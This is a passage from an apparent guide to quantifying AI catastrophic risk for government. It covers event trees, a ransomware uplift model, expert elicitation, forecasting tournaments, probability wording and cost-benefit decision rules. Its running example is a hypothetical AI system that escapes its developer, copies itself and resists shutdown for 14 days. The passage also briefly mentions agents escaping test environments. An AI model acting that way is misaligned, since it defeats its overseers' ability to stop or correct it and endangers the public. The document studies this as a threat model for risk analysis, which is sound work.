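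In the earlier loss-of-control scenario, a system escapes, survives for 14 days and causes at least 41 deaths in the UK before October 2031. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of an escape is 20%, the chance that an escaped system survives that long is 10%, and the chance that a surviving system then causes that many deaths is 5%. Multiplying these gives the scenario's probability, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1%.

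The three inputs are not equally reliable. Testers can measure some of the skills a system needs to escape, and this summer's break-ins provide related cases, but nobody has observed the last step. If the probability of that step could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%, the overall probability could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, however well the assessor knows the first two inputs. Splitting the event into steps shows where most of the uncertainty comes from but doesn't remove it.

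### Missing routes and linked steps

A tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume engineers can list in advance the ways a system fails. That assumption suits a reactor with known parts better than an AI system that works on almost any task. The three-step chain above leaves out an employee who helps the system escape, a thief who runs a stolen copy, and a hobbyist who sets a downloaded model loose. If each of those routes also had a 0.1% chance of ending in the same harm, the total probability would be about 0.4%.

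Analysts can also underestimate a probability by adding steps that the event doesn't need. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a combined probability of about 11%, so someone who wants a low number can get one this way.

The most serious errors come from treating linked steps as independent. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The fire disabled several safety systems at once because their cables ran close together. An analyst who had multiplied the failure rates of those systems would have far underestimated the risk of their failing together. A review committee concluded in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

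Dependence between steps can change the estimated probability of an attack succeeding by a factor of 100. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers succeed at each one 20% of the time on average. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.03% of the time. But suppose one attacker in ten is highly skilled and succeeds at each step 80% of the time, while the others succeed about 13% of the time. The average across all attackers is still 20% for a single step, but the whole attack now succeeds 3.3% of the time. Skilled attackers make up 40% of those who get past the first step, so the success rate at the second step is 40% instead of 20%, and it rises further at later steps.

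An AI system able to escape unnoticed is probably also good at staying hidden. The 10% in the loss-of-control example must therefore describe systems that have already escaped, and an expert who pictures an average system will give too low a figure. Some modellers handle this dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which steps depend on which and lets analysts update the estimates as evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues note that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated probabilities for these networks.

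### A ransomware model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Each covers one kind of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They worked in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider range of attacks.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success.
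3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose AI test scores that could signal a change in those factors.
5. Ask experts how much each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that draws thousands of random values from each expert's ranges.

In one scenario, experienced criminal groups steal and encrypt the data of small and medium-sized companies. The second column below gives the central estimates without AI. The third uses new estimates for the best AI of autumn 2025 wherever Murray and colleagues obtained them.

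| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 66% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Find the valuable systems | 85% | Not re-estimated |
| Move to other computers | 65% | 70% |
| Collect data | 90% | Not re-estimated |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | Not re-estimated |
| Send the data out | 85% | Not re-estimated |
| Encrypt files and disable backups | 80% | 82% |
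| All nine | 6.4% | About 10% |

The last figure in the table is calculated with the four other steps at their original values. No step's probability rose by more than about 11 percentage points, but the probability of completing the attack rose by about 60%.

For the world without AI, Murray and colleagues assumed ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 0.064 probability of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per success. That gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. They could check this estimate because it implies that each group member takes in about $210,000 a year before costs, which seemed plausible for this kind of crime. Modellers of a risk without precedent have no such figure to compare their results with.

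The estimates of AI risk are much weaker. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each had to give 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario alone, so for the other eight scenarios the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts. The table's figures for AI risk also come from these simulated experts. When both groups assessed the ransomware scenario, they gave similar probabilities for the steps, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

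In the models, AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce the risk in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The models also leave out any improvement in defences, and AI has become much better at hacking since they ran the models.

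The method has a more basic problem with new kinds of attack, because it multiplies the number of attackers without AI by the increase expected from AI. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a uranium plant, that number is zero, and so is the result. The assessor has to estimate the number of future attackers directly, with no record to adjust. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the six steps in a general form that could apply to biological attacks and loss of control, where this problem is worse.

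### Asking experts

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early models of AI risk have to rely heavily on expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants. Elicitation procedures differ mainly in how much the experts talk to one another and whether they have to agree.

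In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over two or more rounds. Delphi suits groups whose members live far apart or differ in rank, since a junior analyst can disagree with a general anonymously. Its weakness is that people may move their answers towards the middle just because the others' answers are there.

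The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts. They first research the question and answer it alone, then discuss their differences, and finally give second estimates privately, which the organisers combine. For each quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies in the range. Suppose an expert gives a range of 2% to 10%, a best guess of 5% and a confidence of 60%. To compare this with other answers, the organisers stretch the range to 90% confidence by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 0.5% to 12.5%. IDEA is a good choice when an assessor has several weeks and wants discussion without forced agreement.

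Murray and colleagues used IDEA with their nine experts, and the results show that such judgements can be uneven. Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should usually give wider ranges, since the disagreement is a reason for doubt. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range averaged 0.38, but it ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure supplied for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked that figure.

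The Sheffield framework, which statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, aims to produce a single probability curve. Experts write down their own judgements, then meet with a trained facilitator and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The method takes a lot of time per question, so it works best when a decision depends on one or two quantities. It would be a poor choice for the last step of the loss-of-control chain, because the agreed curve could hide a disagreement that ministers need to know about.

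### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The method, called the classical model, begins with perhaps ten or more "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a value with a 95% chance of being too high. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers fall into the bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

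If s is the share of answers that actually fell into each bin over N questions, the mismatch is:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score C is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch through bad luck:

C = P(χ² with 3 degrees of freedom > 2N × I(s, p))

Calibration alone would reward an expert who always gave enormous ranges. Cooke therefore adds an information score K, which is higher for narrower ranges:

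K = average over the questions of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the question's plausible range that bin i covers. An expert's weight is C × K if C reaches a chosen minimum, and zero otherwise. The organisers then scale the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose expert A answers 20 seed questions, and the true values fall into the four bins 2, 9, 8 and 1 times. Expert B gives narrower ranges, and the true values fall into the bins 4, 6, 6 and 4 times. A's calibration score is about 0.83. B's is about 0.006, because eight true values fell outside B's ranges when only two should have. Even if B's information score is 2 and A's is 1, A gets about 99% of the weight.

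In 2017 Cooke and Abigail Colson re-examined 33 studies that had used the method. Cooke is not a neutral judge, since the method is his own. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. On a score that multiplied calibration by information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, since calibration on the held-back questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights. An assessor of catastrophic risks should be careful about trading calibration for narrower ranges, because a range that is slightly too narrow may cut off the worst outcomes.

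The method suits quantities that resemble the seed questions. For the first step of the loss-of-control chain, organisers could use a seed question that asks experts to predict how an upcoming model will do on AISI's cyber ranges, but they can't write one that closely resembles human extinction.

### How to combine 0.1%, 1% and 10%

Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 11.1%/3 = 3.7%. Another common method converts each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean and converts the result back:

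(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.111111)^(1/3) = 0.0104, or a probability of about 1.0%

The two methods give answers that differ by a factor of almost four, using the same expert estimates. They are also sensitive to different experts. If the most worried expert moves from 10% to 50%, the arithmetic mean rises to 17% and the geometric mean to only 2.1%. If the least worried expert moves from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to 0.2%. A single estimate of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero.

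How to average experts' probabilities depends on why the experts disagree. If each has a different theory of how the danger works, and each theory is equally likely to be right, probability theory requires the arithmetic mean. If they share a theory but make random errors in reading the evidence, the geometric mean of odds is often better, since one extreme answer affects it less. Disagreement about loss of control seems to come mostly from different theories. Murray and colleagues drew equally from each expert in their simulation, which amounts to an arithmetic mean.

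However, the arithmetic mean depends heavily on who takes part. A fourth expert who said 90% would raise it from 3.7% to 25%. The Australian study of 64 experts may have had the same problem. Publishing every estimate alongside the average lets readers see whether one person's estimate accounts for most of it.

Assessors also need to combine estimates in the right order. Compounding a 3.7% annual risk over 20 years gives a 53% chance of at least one disaster. But if one of the three experts is right for the whole period, the assessor should calculate each expert's 20-year figure first (2%, 18% and 88%) and then average them, which gives only 36%.

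### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to settle such disagreements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to the same answers.

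Participants first forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, and later in mixed teams. They could win money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Since nobody could check forecasts for 2100 in time to pay out, the organisers also asked participants to predict what others would say.

The groups remained far apart on AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

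One likely reason is that forecasters don't expect errors about the year 2100 to be exposed soon enough to embarrass them. Another, suggested by later work with worried and sceptical forecasters, is that the two sides were waiting for different evidence. Worried participants said they would learn most from progress in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. Sceptics mostly wanted evidence of new lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

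Some of the tournament's shorter questions have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172. Both groups badly underestimated AI. The figures below are the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
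| Score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes, but all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. The evidence is therefore closer to a single observation that favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios of the two columns gives about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent. The evidence also concerns the speed of progress, and a person could expect fast progress but little danger.

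Experts may tend to expect rapid change in their own fields. In climate technology they were wrong in the other direction, overestimating progress. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is good evidence for pooling.

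### Forecasts of biological attack

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalists how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how AI would change that likelihood (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert gave a yearly chance of 0.3% as a baseline. This rose to 1.5% if language models reached several specified capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, a constant yearly chance of 0.3% amounts to a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5% amounts to 14%.

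*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that AI models had already reached some of those capabilities when the institute published the study. The experts also thought that safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk back close to the baseline. These conditional questions are more useful to a government than a single forecast of catastrophe, because they link a test result to a change in risk, and that change to a measure that could reverse it.

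A later study compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial, in which the organisation Active Site tested whether access to mid-2025 language models improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. Participants in the forecasting study also thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement in skill, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. That makes sense in a pathway model, because laboratory skill is one of several steps towards an outbreak.

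After the participants saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, their risk estimates moved noticeably closer together. The tournament's debates had no such effect. The biology question was narrower and the studies differed in other ways, but governments that want experts to agree may do better to fund experiments than more discussion.

### The record of intelligence analysts

Governments already employ professional forecasters, and some have a strong record. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had assigned numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports. In 94% of cases, they gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation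 in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

The analysts were too cautious. Events they called unlikely happened less often than they predicted, and events they called likely happened more often. Mandel and Barnes found that making every forecast more extreme cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they found good calibration and the same excessive caution in about 2,000 forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers.

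Some of this success may come from leaving out forecasts that could not be scored. In the 2014 study, about 16% of the forecasts had no numerical probability, and about a fifth of the rest were too vague to judge clearly. Mandel and Barnes recalculated the accuracy with pessimistic assumptions about these cases, and it remained good.

The bigger difficulty for risks without precedent is that the analysts forecast common events, about a year ahead at most. The published figures imply that these events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time. The analysts' scale had no value between 0 and 10%, so they couldn't use it to distinguish a one-in-eleven chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

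The correction that worked well on these forecasts would be reckless for rare events. It replaced each forecast f with t = f^2.2/(f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2). This lowers 10% to 0.8%, which suited analysts who overstated small risks. But it also lowers 1% to 0.004%, and nothing in the Canadian data supports dividing a 1% risk of catastrophe by about 250.

### Whether short-run skill carries over

The argument for trusting good short-term forecasters on unprecedented events is that their skill seems to be general. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis: Drivers of Prediction Accuracy in World Politics* analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events and found that individuals' skill was surprisingly consistent over two years. Open-mindedness, training in probability and teamwork all predicted better results, and should help with any uncertain question. The superforecasters' success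 with the laboratory trial shows that good forecasters can beat specialists even on an unfamiliar technical subject.

The tournament provides the main evidence against the idea that short-term forecasting skill carries over to unprecedented risks. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so choosing the best short-term forecasters would not have shown whether 0.38% or 3% was closer to the truth. This evidence isn't strong, because the groups differed little in accuracy and 38 questions are too few to distinguish forecasters' skill very well. But there is also reason to expect skill to fail here, because forecasters do well on most short-term questions by assuming that things will continue much as they are, and an unprecedented catastrophe is by definition a case in which they don't.

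Small probabilities are also very hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% to each of a set of rare events and another gives 1%. If none of the events happens, both forecasters look right. Casting doubt on the 1% would take about 300 independent questions with no event, as with the count of quiet years, and nobody has that many about AI catastrophes.

Skill at short-run forecasting probably carries over to some steps of a pathway but not others. Some questions resolve soon and resemble ones that forecasters have already answered, such as whether a model will complete a defended cyber range next year or whether an agent will get out of a test environment again. An assessor can score experts on these questions and weight their estimates for the early steps accordingly. No such scores exist for the final step, from a system nobody can stop to mass deaths. For that step, the assessor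 should report each group's estimate separately, with its reasons, and shouldn't choose between the groups based on their record on the early steps.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will show whether forecasting skill lasts over eight years, a much shorter period than the one to 2100.

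## Writing the judgement and deciding what to do

An assessor has to word a probability so that a minister reads it as intended. American and British agencies each have an official scale for this. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, contains the American one. The British scale, the "probability yardstick", comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for analysts across government. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version.

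| US range | US terms | UK range (approximate) | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote | Above 0 to 5% | Remote chance |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 10–20% | Highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable | 25–35% | Unlikely |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 40% to under 50% | Realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% | Likely or probable |
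| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–90% | Highly likely |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95% to under 100% | Almost certain |

The two scales don't quite match. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK one, so allies who exchange reports need to include the percentages.

### Likelihood and confidence

Under both systems, analysts should state their confidence separately from the likelihood. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a laboratory might also put the chance that it is hiding a model at 50%, but with low confidence, because one new document could move the estimate to 10% or 90%.

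PHIA uses three ratings (high, moderate and low). Analysts choose one by considering the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where possible, how to reduce it.

American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could easily take "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is unlikely. The rules on explaining confidence came partly from the intelligence failure on Iraq. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons used confidence language without explaining it. Congress later required reviews of how well intelligence products express uncertainty.

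A rating of "low" doesn't show whether the evidence is mixed or missing. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe, how strongly it counts against one, and how much they don't know. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe could mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, claiming complete knowledge of the evidence. The expert could also mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, keeping the same ratio of evidence for and against but admitting to knowing almost nothing. A minister would probably want to fund more research in the second case.

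### One in a hundred and one in a thousand

The lowest American band starts at 1%, so a one-in-a-hundred risk is at the bottom of it and a one-in-a-thousand risk is below it. An analyst with only these terms would probably call both "remote". The British term "remote chance" covers both, as well as a one-in-a-million risk. For an event that would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion at one in a hundred, $1 billion at one in a thousand and $1 million at one in a million.

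Adding more words to the scale wouldn't help much. Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks*, asked 49 ear, nose and throat surgeons which terms they used for the risks of an operation. They gave 84 terms, 56 of which came from only one surgeon each. Members of the public then tried to find a different word for each of ten probabilities, most of them small, and typically couldn't. Official scales also disagree. A 4% chance of a side effect is "common" under the European Union's wording for medicines, while the UN's climate panel would call the same probability "very unlikely".

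Harris and colleagues recommend numbers for low probabilities, and an assessor could write:

> There is a remote chance (about 1 in 1,000) that this will happen before October 2031. Plausible estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

The central figure is useful even when the range is wide. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, by Mandel, Tran and colleagues, reports experiments in which people calculated more accurately with single probabilities than with words, but ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 gave them no advantage over words.

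PHIA prefers words because a figure such as 55% can look more precise than the evidence allows. That concern is fair, but a published range addresses most of it. The argument goes back at least to January 1976, when, according to the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages into two of its main product lines.

### What readers think the words mean

In 1951 American intelligence called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, took this to mean about a 65% chance. Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability* that when Kent asked the members of his own board, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

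Readers still disagree about as much. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran an online quiz that asked more than 5,000 people to put numbers on 19 phrases. He reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that "realistic possibility" produced the widest spread. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated from the same data that the middle 80% of answers for that phrase ran from 25% to 80%, although its official British meaning is 40–50%. For "remote chance", they ran from 1% to 20%. The participants chose to take a quiz about probability and were mostly well educated, so the general public may disagree even more.

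Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways to reduce the confusion. They showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports, asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind, and measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 percentage points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

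| What readers saw | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Words only | 32% |
| Words with a link to the official table | 39% |
| Words with the range in a pop-up | 40% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people who could open the table ever did. An agency that prints its scale at the back of a report should therefore expect most readers to ignore it. The study covered only the four terms from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so it doesn't show how well brackets work for "remote".

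Analysts can get used to writing numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose members at first worried that numbers would look like scientific measurements. The analysts came to accept the numbers, which drew more attention to the judgements themselves.

Describing a probability in words can also imply advice the analyst didn't intend. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly than any recommendation. A minister who reads that a catastrophe is "remote" may conclude that it isn't worth spending money on. Some writers may want that effect. In the experiments reported in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024), people who had to communicate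 a numerical estimate used language strategically to persuade readers.

### When a measure is worth its cost

Whether a remote risk is worth spending on depends on what the measure costs and how well it works. Suppose a measure costs C a year and removes a fraction r of the yearly chance p of a loss L. It prevents an expected loss of p × r × L, so it pays when:

p > C / (r × L)

A measure that costs $200 million a year and removes a tenth of the chance of a $1 trillion loss has a threshold of $200 million / (0.1 × $1 trillion) = 0.2%. Three experts who put the yearly chance at 0.1%, 1% and 10% would reach these results:

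| Yearly chance | Expected loss prevented | After paying for the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 1% | $1 billion | +$800 million |
| 10% | $10 billion | +$9.8 billion |

The three experts' estimates differ by up to a factor of 100, but two of the experts would buy the measure. Officials would also buy it whichever way they pooled the estimates, since both averages worked out earlier (3.7% and 1.0%) are well above the 0.2% threshold. If the measure cost $2 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and the decision would depend on which average they used.

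The word "remote" would have been useless for this decision, because the threshold falls inside the British band and below the American one.

The calculation is just as sensitive to r as to p, though people argue about r much less. If the measure removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would rise from 0.2% to 2%. Evidence about whether a safeguard works can therefore be as useful as evidence about the danger, and it is often easier to get. A measure that passes the threshold may still not be the best use of the money, because another one might remove twice as much risk for the same price.

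### Choosing without an agreed probability

Under deep uncertainty, experts can't agree on the probability p, or even on a model for estimating it. Robust decision-making is a method for such cases that grew out of work in the early 1990s at RAND, an American research institute. Lempert and Popper recall working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies, while their colleague Steve Bankes was studying how imperfect computer models could still inform policy.

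Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, ask which actions today fit our long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring. Planners first propose a strategy. A computer then tests it against a very large number of plausible futures and looks for those in which it does badly. The planners describe what these futures have in common, change the strategy to cope with them, and run the test again. They want a strategy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

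For the $200 million measure, the test would vary both the yearly chance and the share of the risk that the measure removes. The measure loses money if the product of the two is below 0.02%. To do better than break even, it has to remove more than a fifth of the risk if the yearly chance is 0.1%, but only more than a fiftieth if the chance is 1%. Officials who will never agree about the yearly chance might still agree that the measure removes at least a fiftieth of the risk, in which case it could lose money only if the yearly chance is below 1%.

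The computer can only search the futures that somebody has built into the model. Lempert (2015) lists Colorado River basin management among the method's applications, and water planners can simulate a river fairly well. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI system escaping its developer, so an AI version of the test would be much cruder.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is another rule that needs no agreed probability. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

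Suppose a government can do nothing, fund the small measure above, or fund a large programme that costs $4 billion a year and removes 40% of the risk. Each cell gives the yearly cost in billions of dollars, including the remaining expected loss, with the regret in brackets.

| Option | Chance is 0.1% | Chance is 1% | Chance is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0 (0) | 10.0 (0.8) | 100.0 (36.0) | 36.0 |
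| Small measure | 1.1 (0.1) | 9.2 (0) | 90.2 (26.2) | 26.2 |
| Large programme | 4.6 (3.6) | 10.0 (0.8) | 64.0 (0) | 3.6 |

Minimax regret favours the large programme, which wastes at most $3.6 billion a year. If officials leave out the 10% estimate, the rule favours the small measure instead, with a largest regret of only $0.1 billion. This gives great influence to whoever supplies the most alarming figure. Officials should therefore publish the result with and without that figure, and ask what mechanism it is based on.

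### Agreeing triggers and paying for information

A government can decide in stages. *Iterative Steps of Robust Decision Making*, which deals with water planning, describes adaptive plans that combine investments to make now, signposts to watch, and investments to make later if the signposts show they are needed.

In the example above, the large programme becomes a better buy than the small measure once the yearly chance exceeds about 1.3%. Officials who think the chance is 0.5% should therefore start with the small measure. Suppose they have a warning indicator that is eight times as likely to go off when the threat is real as when it isn't. An alarm would raise their estimate to about 3.9%, so they can agree now to start the large programme if the alarm goes off. They would need the money, staff and legal powers in place beforehand. They should also agree when to stop, since a temporary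 programme could otherwise easily become permanent.

Officials can also pay to find out more. If they give the three estimates equal weight, the large programme costs an average of $26.2 billion a year, counting the remaining losses. If they could learn from a perfect study which estimate was right, they could choose the best option for that estimate, and the average would fall to about $24.7 billion. The study would be worth up to $1.5 billion for each year they used its answer.

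Waiting for the study could easily cost more than that. A year on the small measure instead of the large programme costs $7.3 billion more on average, and the study would take about five years to earn that back. The government would do better to start the large programme and run the study alongside it, provided it can cancel the programme afterwards. If it can't, waiting becomes more attractive. A study also has no value for a decision it can't change. The small measure, for example, is worth its cost whether the chance is 1% or 3%.

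### Acting on thin evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. People who favour early action stress the second danger, because the first conclusive evidence of an unprecedented catastrophe could be the catastrophe itself. They also point out that models improve within months while laws take years, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

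The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known critics of basing policy on such fears. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI is too unlike any past event for anyone to estimate its odds from experience, and that no theory exists from which to calculate them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative insights, but think probability estimates are not justified well enough to be a legitimate basis for policy. They prefer to build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, for example by improving cyber defences.

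The threshold rule shows why they worry. If somebody values the loss at $1,000 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the $200 million measure pays for itself when the yearly chance of that loss is one in 500,000, and no evidence could show that the true chance is lower. With a large enough loss, the same reasoning would justify almost any restriction. Exaggerating a threat can do great damage, as the Iraq war showed, and restrictions on AI could delay medical research or leave a few companies in control of the technology.

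The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid the judgement by declining to state a number. If it rejects the $200 million measure as too expensive, it is acting as though the chance is below 0.2% or the measure works less well than claimed, and either belief needs justifying. Resilience also helps less when the harm is too fast or too severe to recover from. Critics can answer that this doesn't make anyone's 1% estimate reliable, and that officials can compare measures by their costs and by the harms they already know about.

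*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a way to make such arguments more concrete. Writers produce a detailed account of a catastrophe, including what could have prevented or limited it, and insurance underwriters then price the risk. One account begins with a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Underwriters have practice with rare losses, but *Dark Speculation* doesn't claim that the method removes deep ambiguity. A vivid story may also lead underwriters to set the price too high.

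The two sides disagree more about the probabilities than about what to do next. Model testing, incident reports, faster software repairs and backup power for hospitals are fairly cheap and would help in many futures, so thin evidence is a poor reason to delay them. The serious dispute is over measures that are expensive or hard to undo, such as banning open-weight models above a certain ability. A government can't reverse the release of such a model, so wrongly delaying it for three months is easier to correct than wrongly allowing it. But a delay that officials keep renewing is a ban in practice, so they should have to produce new evidence each time they extend it.

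### A model assessment

The example below returns to the loss-of-control scenario. Its events and test results are real, but the probabilities are the invented ones from the earlier event tree, and the indicators are illustrative. It follows the American rules by putting the main judgement first, considering another explanation, and stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. PHIA also asks analysts to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions, so the example marks the step for which there is no information.

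> **Loss of control of an AI system: threat to the UK**
> December 2026
>
> **Judgement.** There is a remote chance (about 1 in 1,000) that the scenario below will happen. This is the first assessment of it.
>
> **Scenario.** Before October 2031, an AI system copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps running for at least 14 days after the developer starts trying to stop it. Its actions during that time cause at least 41 deaths in the UK.
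>
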